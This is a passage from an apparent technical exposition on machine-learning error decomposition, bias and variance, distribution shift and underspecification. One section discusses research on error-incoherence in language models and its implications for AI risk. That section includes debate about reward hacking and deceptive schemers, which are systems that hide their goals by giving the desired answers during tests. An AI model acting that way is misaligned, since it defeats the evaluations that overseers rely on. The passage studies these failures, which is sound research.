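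A team with only 50,000 labelled images cannot run the full comparison between reused and fresh data, and a team with five million would normally train on all of them. A team can still run a smaller version by training one copy of the network on a tenth of its data for ten passes and another on all of it for one. Nakkiran and colleagues did something similar with real photographs of dogs and birds, comparing 120 passes over 10,000 images with fewer than eight passes over 155,000. Such a test measures how much error reusing the smaller dataset adds, which may differ from the amount for the full dataset.

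### Comparing with a constructed network

Jiao and colleagues avoid the choice among minimisers by using a different reference. They take a network g that an approximation theorem constructs from the target function. Nobody can build g in practice, because the target is unknown, but the theorem specifies its architecture and limits its weights. The excess risk then satisfies

excess risk ≤ [R(g) − R(Bayes)] + [R̂(returned) − R̂(g)] + 2 × uniform deviation

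The middle bracket replaces the empirical optimisation gap. It is never larger than that gap, and it is negative whenever the returned model fits the sample better than g does.

The change is needed because proofs about training require a concrete reference. These proofs use parallel networks, which add up the weighted outputs of many small subnetworks that receive the same input. Training starts with random weights inside the subnetworks and zero weights on their outputs. If there are enough subnetworks, some will by chance start close to each component of g. Training then mainly has to find good output weights, which is a convex problem when the other weights are fixed.

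The training rule is projected gradient descent, which moves the weights back within set limits after each step. This keeps the inner weights near their starting values and the output weights small in total. For regression with ReLU subnetworks, the procedure returns the weights from the step with the lowest training error. Jiao and colleagues also describe versions for solving differential equations, including one with projected SGD. Another result, for networks with logistic units, needs no projection but uses full-batch gradient descent.

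None of these results covers ordinary fully connected or convolutional networks trained in the usual way. The ReLU theorem also requires the number of subnetworks to grow faster than any fixed power of the sample size n. For a target function of ten inputs with a bounded slope, the guaranteed squared error falls roughly as n^(−1/12), while the best possible rate is n^(−1/6). Reducing the guaranteed error tenfold therefore takes about a trillion times as many examples, compared with a million times at the best rate.

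The bound does not explain a particular model's error either. The middle bracket is zero or negative for any model that fits the data perfectly. In the two-weight example, it would have the same value for (0.8, 0.4) and (0, 2), and the same uniform deviation would have to cover both unless the limits on the weights excluded (0, 2). The bound no longer depends on which minimiser an analyst names, but it cannot measure how much the particular solution the optimiser reached contributed to the test error.

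### One pass through the data

In the examples so far, the training error was zero and the generalisation gap was large. The reverse happens when a model sees each training example only once, which *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) reports was usual for early large language models. The loss on each new batch is effectively a held-out measurement, because it is computed before the model learns from that batch. The recorded training loss therefore stays close to the held-out loss, whether or not the model has seen enough data.

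We can calculate this exactly in the toy problem with constant predictions, where the model predicts the average of the outcomes seen so far and updates it after each new example. After five examples, its expected loss on the next one equals its average population risk of 1.50, so the recorded gap is zero, although the average estimation error is 0.25. The team would see a gap only if it measured the model's loss on the five examples the model had already seen.

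For very large datasets, the loss on examples a model has already seen is close to its held-out loss. Nakkiran and colleagues expect all models to have a small generalisation gap with a billion or more examples, so architectures would differ mainly in how quickly they reach a low loss. More text would still lower the loss of a language model with no gap, although by the usual argument such a model has no generalisation problem and needs no more data. In the refitted scaling law, the term that shrinks with more tokens makes up nearly half of Chinchilla's excess risk.

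That term reflects both more text and more steps, and the bootstrap comparison can separate their effects. One copy of the model could train for more steps on text it had already seen, and another for the same number of steps on new text. The original model was short of steps if both copies improved equally, and short of data if only the copy trained on new text improved.

This comparison has become more relevant as high-quality human text runs short. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* describes how researchers have moved from asking whether to reuse data to asking how to reuse it. Earlier researchers warned that repetition could cause memorisation, and a common rule of thumb was to make at most four passes over the data, but the developers of the language model Phi-4 reported gains from up to 12 passes over synthetic data.

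When a model is trained on the same data repeatedly, a gap can open between its training loss and its held-out loss while the held-out loss is still falling. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes mixture-of-experts language models, which use only some of their weights for each token, trained for about 14 passes over a collection of Wikipedia articles. One of them had a training loss of 3.39 and a held-out loss of 3.52, a gap of 0.13, though its held-out loss had fallen by 0.013 over the last 10,000 steps. A conventional network with 93 times as many active weights had a gap of only 0.02.

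## How bias and variance differ from the three parts

Bias and variance also divide a model's error, but they differ from approximation error and estimation error. Brown and Ali collected more than a dozen texts that treat the two pairs as the same, including Barron's 1994 paper on neural networks, a 2016 version of Rosenberg's slides and the paper by Dubois and colleagues. A team that equates bias with approximation error will take low bias as proof that its architecture is good enough and high bias as proof that it is not, and either conclusion can be wrong.

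### Averages over repeated training

The three-part identity holds for a single trained model, whereas bias and variance need many. Imagine drawing a new training set of n examples again and again, and training a model on each. At every input x these models give a range of predictions, with some average f̄(x). For squared loss, the average risk of the models is then

average risk = Bayes risk + bias + variance

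- **Bias** is the squared distance between the average prediction f̄(x) and the Bayes predictor, averaged over inputs. Some writers call this quantity "squared bias".
- **Variance** is the squared distance between one model's prediction and the average prediction, averaged over models and inputs.

In the toy problem with constant predictions, suppose every training run uses five examples, starts at 0 and stops halfway to the sample mean. Over many samples, the returned constant averages 0 and has a variance of 0.0625. The Bayes predictor is 0.5 or −0.5, so the bias is 0.25. Now suppose we add 2 to every outcome, which makes 2 the best constant, and keep the same training rule. The returned constant then averages 1, which is halfway from 0 to 2. The table gives both cases, averaged over training samples.

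| | Best constant is 0 | Best constant is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Estimation error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Optimisation error | −0.1875 | 0.8125 |
| Excess risk | 0.3125 | 1.3125 |
| Bias | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Variance | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

The shift raises both the optimisation error and the bias by 1. Every run now stops short in the same direction, so unfinished training produces a consistent error instead of a scattered one. An analyst who took bias to mean approximation error would attribute 1.25 of the excess risk to the architecture, although a richer class could remove only 0.25 of it.

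### The theorem of Brown and Ali

Brown and Ali connect the two decompositions through what they call the centroid model. For squared loss, this is the model that outputs the average prediction f̄(x) at every input. They use its risk to split the average estimation error in two:

- **Estimation bias** is the centroid's risk minus the risk of the best-in-class predictor.
- **Estimation variance** is the average risk of the empirical risk minimiser minus the centroid's risk.

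Their theorem is then

bias = approximation error + estimation bias

variance = optimisation error + estimation variance

where the optimisation error is also an average over training sets.

For squared loss, a predictor's risk exceeds the Bayes risk by its average squared distance from the conditional mean, so the bias equals the centroid's risk minus the Bayes risk. The variance equals the average risk of the returned models minus the centroid's risk, because the models' deviations from the average prediction cancel out. The theorem then follows from adding and subtracting the best-in-class predictor's risk in the expression for the bias, and the empirical risk minimiser's average risk in the expression for the variance.

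In the toy problem, stopping training early affects the bias as well as the variance, even though the optimisation error appears only in the formula for the variance. The centroid is an average of the returned models, so stopping early moves it. When the best constant is 2, the centroid is 1, the estimation bias is 1 and the estimation variance is −0.75. Adding the optimisation error of 0.8125 to the estimation variance gives a variance of 0.0625. Despite their names, both estimation terms here include an effect of stopping early. They are easier to interpret when every run ends at the empirical risk minimiser, as Brown and Ali assume in their experiments.

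### An average that lies outside the class

The estimation bias can be negative, because the centroid need not belong to the hypothesis class. Brown and Ali illustrate this with two regression stumps, which predict one value below a threshold and another above it. One stump has values 6.1 and 9 and a threshold of 1.6, and the other has values 7 and 9.8 and a threshold of 2.1. If both step upwards, their average has three levels, so no single stump can reproduce it.

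Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 3, and the conditional mean of the outcome equals that three-level average. Suppose also that the empirical risk minimiser is Stump 1 for half of all training samples and Stump 2 for the other half, and that training always finds it.

| Input | Stump 1 | Stump 2 | Average, and true mean | Best single stump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | 6.1 | 7 | 6.55 | 6.55 |
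| 1.6 to 2.1 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 8.9 |
| Above 2.1 | 9 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 8.9 |

The bias is zero because the average prediction is right everywhere. The best stump still misses the true mean by 0.9 in the middle range and 0.5 in the upper one, so the approximation error is 0.21 and the estimation bias is −0.21. The variance is 0.323 and accounts for all of the excess risk. More data could remove the estimation error of 0.113, but removing the remaining 0.21 requires a richer class. A team that knew only the bias and variance would conclude that stumps are adequate and that it needs more data.

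Brown and Ali point out that when the estimation bias is negative, the estimation variance must be at least as large as the bias's magnitude, because their sum, the estimation error, cannot be negative. In the stump example, the estimation variance must be at least 0.21.

They also looked for the effect by training regression trees on 1,000 samples of 100 points from a noisy wave. Beyond depth 6, the bias was about zero but the measured approximation error was not. That measurement is probably too high, because they used the best of the 1,000 trained trees as the best-in-class predictor. A tree of depth 7 can divide the input range into 128 equal steps, which would reduce the approximation error for this wave to about 0.06, compared with a noise variance of 9. The experiment does show that averaging the trees removes an error that each of them has.

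The estimation bias cannot be negative if averaging members of the class always gives another member. Linear models have this property under squared loss, and so does logistic regression under its usual loss if the averaging suits that loss. Neural networks of a fixed size generally lack it. The average of two networks with 100 hidden units each is a network with 200 hidden units, and 100 units may not be enough to compute it. Low bias is therefore weak evidence that a neural network's architecture can represent the answer.

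### When the two decompositions agree

For ordinary least squares, which fits a linear model by minimising squared error, Brown and Ali find that bias equals approximation error and variance equals estimation error. The method solves for the minimum exactly, so there is no optimisation error. They also assume that its average fit is the best linear predictor, which makes the estimation bias zero.

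The claim about the average fit also requires either that the true mean is linear or that the inputs stay the same across training sets. Suppose instead that y = x² without noise, x is 1 or 2 with equal chance, the model predicts wx, and each training set has one example. The fitted w is 1 or 2 and averages 1.5, but the best w is 1.8. The bias is 0.625, of which 0.4 is approximation error and 0.225 is estimation bias.

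Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights, breaks the agreement even when the true mean is linear, because the penalty pulls every fit towards zero. A textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman had already split the bias of linear models into "model bias" and "estimation bias", and Brown and Ali prove that this split is a special case of their theorem. Estimation bias can also be negative, which cannot be seen from the linear case.

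For networks that fit their training data exactly, Brown and Ali say the optimisation error is close to zero and attribute the peak in variance during double descent to estimation variance.

### Classification error has no clean split

Unlike the three-part identity, the bias–variance decomposition works only for some losses. In a 2013 manuscript, *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025), Pfau extended it from squared loss to Bregman divergences. These include the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and underlies the usual loss for training classifiers. For the KL divergence, the centroid is a geometric mean of the predicted probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1.

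Under the 0/1 loss, which counts wrong labels, bias and variance do not simply add up to the error. Suppose a team trains many copies of a classifier on different samples, and 70% of them label a certain photograph correctly. The majority is right, so the bias is 0. The variance is the share that disagree with the majority, 0.3, and it raises the error from 0 to 0.3. Now suppose only 30% label another photograph correctly and the rest all give the same wrong label. The bias is 1 and the variance is again 0.3, but here it lowers the error from 1 to 0.7. Because variance raises the error on one photograph and lowers it on the other, the averages of bias and variance over a test set do not add up to the error either.

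Brown and Ali left open the question of which losses have a proper decomposition. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, answers it for continuous losses that are never negative and are zero only when the prediction equals the target. He calls a decomposition clean if the variance does not depend on the labels, the noise does not depend on the predictions, and the bias depends on the labels and predictions only through a central value of each. He proves that only Bregman divergences, possibly after a reversible change of variables, can have a clean decomposition. The only symmetric loss among these is squared distance, up to the same kind of change. He concludes that neither 0/1 loss nor absolute error can have a clean decomposition, which explains why earlier attempts to find one failed.

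One can still add and subtract the centroid's risk for any loss. For 0/1 loss, the centroid is the majority vote. Brown and Ali show that their theorem also holds for the resulting terms, which they call the bias-effect and the variance-effect. For the photograph that most copies get wrong, the variance-effect is −0.3, so it no longer measures how much the predictions vary.

### Which source of variation the average covers

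Variance also depends on what changes from one prediction to the next. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, split it into a part from drawing a different dataset and a part from randomness in the training procedure, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The total is the variance between training runs on the same dataset, averaged over datasets, plus the variance between datasets of the prediction averaged over runs.

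Engineers often estimate a network's uncertainty with a deep ensemble, a set of copies trained on the same data from different random starts. Disagreement among the copies measures only the effect of the training procedure. Jiménez and colleagues tested this on an invented curve by drawing 20 datasets and training ten networks on each. An ordinary ensemble of ten networks underestimated the variance they found.

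The ensemble also failed to detect the bias. On a steep part of the curve, where the data had almost no noise, regularisation kept all the networks from following the true function. Their predictions largely agreed there, and their estimates counted the shared error as noise in the data. Agreement between models is therefore not evidence that they are right or that the remaining error is Bayes risk.

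### Error-incoherence in language models

The most prominent recent use of bias and variance holds the trained model fixed. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask how highly capable AI systems are likely to fail. A system that consistently pursued a wrong goal would have a high bias, and one that behaved erratically would have a high variance. They define error-incoherence as variance's share of the error, with both summed over a set of questions:

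error-incoherence = sum of variances / sum of errors

In summer 2025, they tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were then frontier models, and the openly available Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. Each model attempted every question at least 30 times.

| Task | What varied between attempts | Measure of error |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU) | Ten sets of example questions in the prompt, three attempts with each | KL divergence from the correct answer |
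| Software repair (SWE-bench), 500 tasks | Random sampling of the output | Share of unit tests failed |
| Questions about AI safety, multiple choice | Random sampling of the output | KL divergence from the answer labelled as aligned |
| Questions about AI safety, open-ended | Random sampling of the output | None; only the spread of the answers |

Nobody retrained a model between attempts, so this variance comes from sampling and prompts. It is not the variance in Brown and Ali's theorem, and it does not divide into optimisation error and estimation variance. For a fixed prompt, always picking the most probable next token would remove the variation from sampling without changing any weights. High error-incoherence therefore does not show that a model had too little data or too little training. The bias could come from the architecture, the data, the training run or the objective. Hägele and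 colleagues also assume that the targets contain no noise, so a model that consistently gives the right answer to a question with a wrong answer key would appear biased.

On the software tasks, the error-incoherence of a single unit test equals its pass rate. If the test passes in a share p of the runs, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so variance divided by error is p. A test that passes in 27 of 30 runs scores 0.9, and one that passes in 3 of 30 scores 0.1. Over many tests, the measure is the average pass rate, with each test weighted by its failure rate. High error-incoherence on these tasks means that most failures occur on tests the model can pass on other attempts.

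Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose with the average length of the models' reasoning on a question, or with the number of actions in the software tasks. They call this their most robust finding. The questions with the longest reasoning also had the lowest accuracy, so difficulty could explain the trend. To control for difficulty, they split the attempts at each question at the median length. The longer half had similar accuracy to the shorter half but considerably higher error-incoherence.

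A critic of the paper offered another explanation for the difference between the halves. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only a few of the answers, while a long one can support more. Longer attempts would then have more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering. The comparison cannot rule this out, because the experimenters did not control the length of an attempt. They did control the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, and raising it lowered error-incoherence slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The evidence supports a correlation between length and inconsistent errors, but does not show that longer reasoning causes them.

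Averaging several attempts had a clearer effect. When o4-mini attempted each GPQA question 320 times, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical for a system that acts in the world, because it cannot undo its actions and try again.

The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Errors on the hardest questions also became less consistent with size in the Gemma 3 family, but not in Llama 3. The abstract emphasises that larger models were more incoherent in several settings. In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the critic RobertM calls that headline claim "basically false" and objects that in most experiments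 consistency stayed the same or improved with size. One of the paper's authors replied that the overall result depends on how one weighs the experiments. The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, which fits the results better.

The strongest trend with size came from an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate an algorithm that descends step by step to the lowest point of a four-dimensional, bowl-shaped function. Bias fell much faster than variance as the transformers got larger, which Hägele and colleagues interpret as learning the right objective sooner than learning to pursue it reliably. The transformers always chose the most probable next token, so the variance here is the spread of their end points from 4,096 starting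 positions, not the effect of random sampling. RobertM objects that the small transformers' bias comes from a lack of ability, not from a tendency to pursue other goals. The objection seems right, since a transformer that imitates the algorithm poorly can keep missing the lowest point in the same direction without aiming at anything else.

### From the ratio to AI risk

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They think this makes it relatively more important to study badly chosen training objectives and reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its objective.

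RobertM replies with the example of a model that has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. If that bias is already squared, the model's error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, is 99.9%, but this is no reason to expect it to avoid pursuing harmful goals. By the same measure, a rock, or a broken model that always gives the same answer, would count as highly coherent. The ratio also adds up errors over all questions, so a model that is erratic on a thousand trivial questions and consistently harmful on one could still have high error-incoherence.

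The revised blog post answers that the measure concerns the kind of error, and that total error falls as models grow. One of the authors added in discussion that a model dominated by variance would still be safer, because any wrong goal it pursued would differ from one run to the next. This is a fair defence of measuring the ratio, but it does not answer RobertM's main point, because predicting harm requires knowing the size of the consistent errors and their consequences, as well as their share of the total.

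RobertM also complains that the paper assumes there are no deceptive schemers, systems that hide their real goals. The same author replied that a schemer would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers did not want. That is true only when the schemer acts on its goal. If it gives the desired answers throughout a test, it has neither bias nor variance on that test.

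Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. They believe that the objectives in their tasks had no serious flaws, which limits how far their results extend. If an objective is flawed, they expect that flaw to account for most of the error as models improve, because training would reduce the rest. By their account, more capable systems with badly chosen objectives would therefore fail in consistent ways.

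Some of the dispute was about wording. *The Hot Mess of AI* originally called its measure "incoherence". The researchers accepted that this word suggests other things, such as how well a system sticks to a plan, and changed it to "error-incoherence", although the abstract listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR still uses the old term. They also conceded that the original blog post overstated some implications for superintelligent systems.

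Another response to the paper argues that the measure combines at least three failures with different remedies. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, it may act without seeking information it could have got by asking one question, or it may have all the relevant information and still choose wrongly because its values are miscalibrated. The response proposes repeating failed runs with the forgotten instruction restated just before the decision, and then with an explicit option to ask for more information. Failures that persist after both changes would suggest a problem with the agent's values. The response predicts that forgetting causes most inconsistent errors in long runs, but it reports no experiment.

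Researchers can trace variation to its source in at least some systems. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) examines a company's question-answering system that retrieves documents before it responds. The system ran ten times on each of 739 questions, and the analysis located the step where each pair of runs first diverged. Most of the divergence began when the system planned what to retrieve. Some of it may have come from the computing infrastructure rather than the language model's sampling. Variance can therefore have several causes even in a fixed system, and measuring its size is not enough to tell them apart.

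## Why the attribution misleads on inputs unlike the training data

Approximation, estimation and optimisation error are all differences between average losses over the training distribution P. Once a model is in use, its inputs come from the deployment distribution Q, and its risk there is

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)]

where the subscript names the distribution. Held-out error estimates the first term, and the three-part split explains how that term exceeds the Bayes risk. The bracket depends on Q, so neither training error nor held-out error measures it. Zhao, whose monograph starts from approximation, optimisation and generalisation, counts distribution shift among the subjects that raise questions beyond those three.

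An analyst can define all the parts under Q instead. The identity still holds, but the analyst then has to decide whether "best in class" means best for P or best for Q.

### The toy problem under a new distribution

Suppose that in the toy problem every input in deployment is x = −1. The rule linking inputs to outcomes stays the same, so outcomes now average −0.5, with noise of variance 1. The risk of a constant c is

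R_Q(c) = 1 + (c + 0.5)²

The Bayes risk is still 1. The class contains the ideal predictor for Q, c = −0.5, so the approximation error falls from 0.25 to 0. But the returned model, c = 0.3, now has a risk of 1 + 0.8² = 1.64, so its excess risk rises from 0.34 to 0.64.

Under Q, the empirical risk minimiser, 0.6, has a risk of 2.21, and the best constant for P, 0, has a risk of 1.25. The other parts depend on which best constant the analyst uses as the reference:

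| Part of the excess risk under Q | Reference is the best constant for Q (−0.5) | Reference is the best constant for P (0) |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1.25 − 1 = 0.25 |
| Estimation error | 2.21 − 1 = 1.21 | 2.21 − 1.25 = 0.96 |
| Optimisation error | 1.64 − 2.21 = −0.57 | 1.64 − 2.21 = −0.57 |
| Excess risk | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The two columns classify 0.25, the error under Q of the best constant for P, differently. The left column lists it as estimation error, which suggests collecting more data. But more data from P would move the minimiser towards 0, so this error would remain even with an unlimited amount. The right column lists it as approximation error, although the class contains a perfect predictor for Q. The right column is the better guide here, because a richer class would help. If the class contained all lines c + wx, enough data from P would lead training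 to 0.5x, which is correct at both inputs.

The right column has a drawback too, because its estimation error can be negative. If the sample mean had been −0.4, the minimiser's risk under Q would have been 1.01, which is 0.24 less than the risk of the best constant for P.

For any constant c, R_Q(c) − R_P(c) = c. A model with c = −0.3 would have the same risk under P as the returned model, 1.34, but a risk of only 1.04 under Q. Average held-out error therefore cannot show which of the two is better for Q. A team could measure the error only on held-out examples with x = −1, but it would need information about Q to choose them.

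### What "failed to generalise" leaves open

Suppose a network has low training error, many more weights than its task seems to need, and low held-out error, but does badly in use. The low held-out error is evidence against a failure to generalise in the statistical sense, because it estimates the population risk under the training distribution P, and the excess risk under P can't be larger than that. A team might still conclude that the network failed to generalise, reasoning that training worked and the network was large enough. If they only mean that the error is higher under Q, the distribution in use, than under P, they are restating what they have already seen.

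At least four causes remain possible. The table shows each in a small problem where the outcome in training is 0.5x plus noise. Training uses unlimited data and finds a predictor with the lowest risk in its class. Unless stated otherwise, x is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

| Cause | Class | Learned predictor | Deployment | Excess risk under P | Excess risk under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The labelling rule changes | wx | 0.5x | Outcomes average −0.5x | 0 | 1 |
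| P never covered the new inputs | wx | 0.5x | x = 3, where outcomes average 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| The best predictor in the class differs between P and Q | c, with x = +1 in 90% of training inputs | 0.4 | x = −1 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| The optimiser chose among predictors that tie on P | w₁x + w₂x³ | 0.25x + 0.25x³ | x = 3, where outcomes average 1.5 | 0 | 36 |

In the last row, x and x³ are equal at both training inputs, so any two weights that add up to 0.5 fit P perfectly. Gradient descent from zero changes both weights equally, so each ends at 0.25, which is an example of implicit bias. At x = 3, this predictor gives 7.5 instead of 1.5.

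More data from P wouldn't help in any row, since the table already assumes an unlimited amount. A changed rule requires labels from Q, and uncovered inputs require examples of those inputs. A richer class or a different mix of training inputs would fix the third problem. A few examples at other values of x would fix the fourth, as would a training method that happened to prefer the right weights. The causes can also occur together.

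None of these problems can arise if the labelling rule is the same under P and Q, P covers every input that Q can produce, and the class contains the Bayes predictor, because the Bayes predictor is then best for both distributions. A model that is nearly perfect under P can still fail under Q, but only if the inputs it gets wrong are rare under P and common under Q.

### A bound with a term that needs labels from Q

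For classification into two classes, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove an upper limit on the error in deployment. Leaving out an allowance for finite samples, it is

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + D + λ

for every classifier h in the class. To define the divergence term D, take any two classifiers in the class and compare how often they disagree on inputs from P and on inputs from Q. D is the largest difference that any pair produces. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of errors on P and Q that a single classifier in the class can achieve.

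The proof compares h with the classifier h* that achieves λ. On Q, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on Q exceeds their disagreement rate on P by at most D. On P, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*). Adding h*'s error rate on Q, D and R_P(h) + R_P(h*) gives the bound.

Held-out error estimates the first term, and unlabelled inputs from both distributions are enough to estimate D. Ben-David and colleagues approximate this kind of divergence by training a classifier to distinguish the two sets of inputs. Estimating λ requires labels from Q, which the team usually lacks. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) states that estimating the corresponding term in its own bound also requires such labels, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) cites an analysis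 of how to estimate λ once some are available. When a network learns its own representation of the inputs, λ also depends on that representation, as *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) points out.

Suppose the inputs stay the same but every label is reversed. D is then zero, and comparing unlabelled inputs would show no change. A classifier with an error of 2% under P has an error of 98% under Q. Every classifier's two errors add up to 100%, so λ is 1 and the bound is 1.02, which holds but is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) derives bounds without λ, but these include a term for the difference between the two labelling rules, so they don't avoid the problem.

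Ben-David and colleagues expect the labelling rules to differ little in practice and regard a small λ as the most relevant case. Enlarging the class never raises λ, but it can raise D. If two classifiers in the class disagree on nearly all inputs from Q and almost none from P, D is close to 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. A team that enlarges its network to remove approximation error may therefore weaken its guarantee for deployment.

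### When only the mix of conditions changes

If P and Q contain the same two conditions in different proportions, the difference in risk has an exact formula. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, writes it for calm periods and crises:

R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = (q − p) × [R₁(f) − R₀(f)]

Here p and q are the shares of crises in training and in deployment, and R₁ and R₀ are the model's risks in a crisis and in calm. In the toy problem, x is −1 for half the inputs in training and all of them in deployment. The returned model's risk is 1.64 when x is −1 and 1.04 when x is +1, so the formula gives 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30, as before.

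Poudel tested the idea on 25 years of daily prices for ten stock indices, using five kinds of model to predict whether the next day's price would rise or fall. Poudel calculated a penalty by multiplying the change in the share of crises by a measure of how different the two regimes look. The penalty's rank correlation with the size of the difference in risk was 0.729 when calculated with the share of crises that actually occurred, but only 0.084, indistinguishable from zero, when calculated from training data alone.

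The high correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the penalty and the difference in risk are both multiples of |q − p|. They would tend to rise together even if the penalty's other factor carried no information. The low correlation is more informative, since it shows that past data were almost no help in predicting how common crises would be.

Poudel calls the habit of blaming the model "structurally incomplete" and concludes that the gap is not the model's fault. The formula supports only the first claim. The gap is the product of one factor from the environment and one from the model, so it can't be divided into a share caused by each. A model that did equally well in both regimes would have no gap, whatever the mix. But a model with no gap isn't necessarily good enough. In the toy problem, the constant 0 has a risk of 1.25 under both distributions, while another constant has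 a risk of 1 under Q.

### A network that could have solved every problem

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a small family of logic puzzles to test whether a network with enough capacity and good held-out results has necessarily learned the right rule. Each puzzle lists some facts ("Alice is happy"), some rules ("if happy and tired, kind") and a query, and the network must predict whether the query follows. A puzzle's depth, from 0 to 6, is the number of reasoning steps it needs.

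The network was BERT, an early transformer, small by today's standards. Zhang and colleagues first set its weights by hand. The first layer reads the puzzle, and each later layer applies the rules once, adding whatever follows to the known facts. With 12 layers, this network solves every puzzle in the family, so the approximation error is zero on any distribution of these puzzles.

They then trained the same architecture in the ordinary way, on puzzles generated by two methods. "Rules first" picks facts and rules at random and computes which statements are true. "Labels first" randomly assigns each statement true or false, then picks facts and rules consistent with those labels. Each dataset had 560,000 puzzles, divided equally among the depths. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

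| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

The experiment rules out several explanations. The laws of logic are the same in both datasets, and either method can produce any puzzle in the family. The class also contains a single predictor that is perfect on both datasets, so the joint error λ is zero and the divergence term D must account for the whole increase in error in the bound. At depth 2, D must be at least 0.469 to account for the last row. But D depends only on the class and the two distributions, so it is equally large for the hand-built network, which makes no mistakes. The bound therefore does not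 explain why the trained network fails.

The held-out results did contain a small sign of the problem. At depth 2, the network trained on labels-first puzzles got 0.1% of the held-out labels-first puzzles wrong, compared with 47% of the rules-first puzzles. The puzzles it gets wrong must therefore be several hundred times as common among rules-first puzzles as among labels-first ones. The puzzles have no noise, so even an error rate as small as 0.1% can't be dismissed as noise.

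Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to statistical regularities in the puzzles. Adding rules can only make more statements provable, so puzzles with many rules tend to have the answer "true". This was the answer to 92.7% of rules-first puzzles with 80 rules. To check whether the network relied on this pattern, they built a rules-first dataset of the same size in which the number of rules no longer predicted the answer for puzzles with up to 80 rules. At depth 6, the original network's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on the rebalanced puzzles. A network trained on the rebalanced puzzles reached 68.1% on labels-first puzzles, up from 57.3%.

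The network did use the number of rules as a cue, but removing that cue recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy. There may be countless other cues, and balancing even three of them for a single combination of values would require at least 55.6 times as many puzzles. Training on both kinds of puzzle didn't solve the problem either. The resulting network scored 95.6% at depth 6 on the mixture but 55.2% on a slightly altered version of labels first.

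As in the two-weight example, the label for this error depends on which minimiser the analyst uses as the reference. If the reference is the hand-built network, all of the error under the new distribution is optimisation error. Much of it would instead be estimation error if the reference were a network that fitted the training puzzles perfectly by relying on their statistics.

### Underspecification

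In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors with about the same held-out error. They separate this from structural failure, where the best predictor on the training distribution P has to rely on something that doesn't hold in deployment. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. Retraining should reproduce a structural failure, whereas an underspecified procedure may return a predictor with different faults each time.

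The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate β and an infectious period of D days. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. An infectious period of 10 days with β = 0.3 and one of 2 days with β = 0.7 both give growth of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 4.5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues generated the data from the model itself, so the model class contains the true process. When they fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast still depended on the starting value of D.

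For neural networks, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from a much bigger collection of images. They changed the random seed between copies, which sets things like the starting weights and the order of the examples. For BiT, they also varied how they set the starting weights for the final training stage. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

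| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in unusual settings) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

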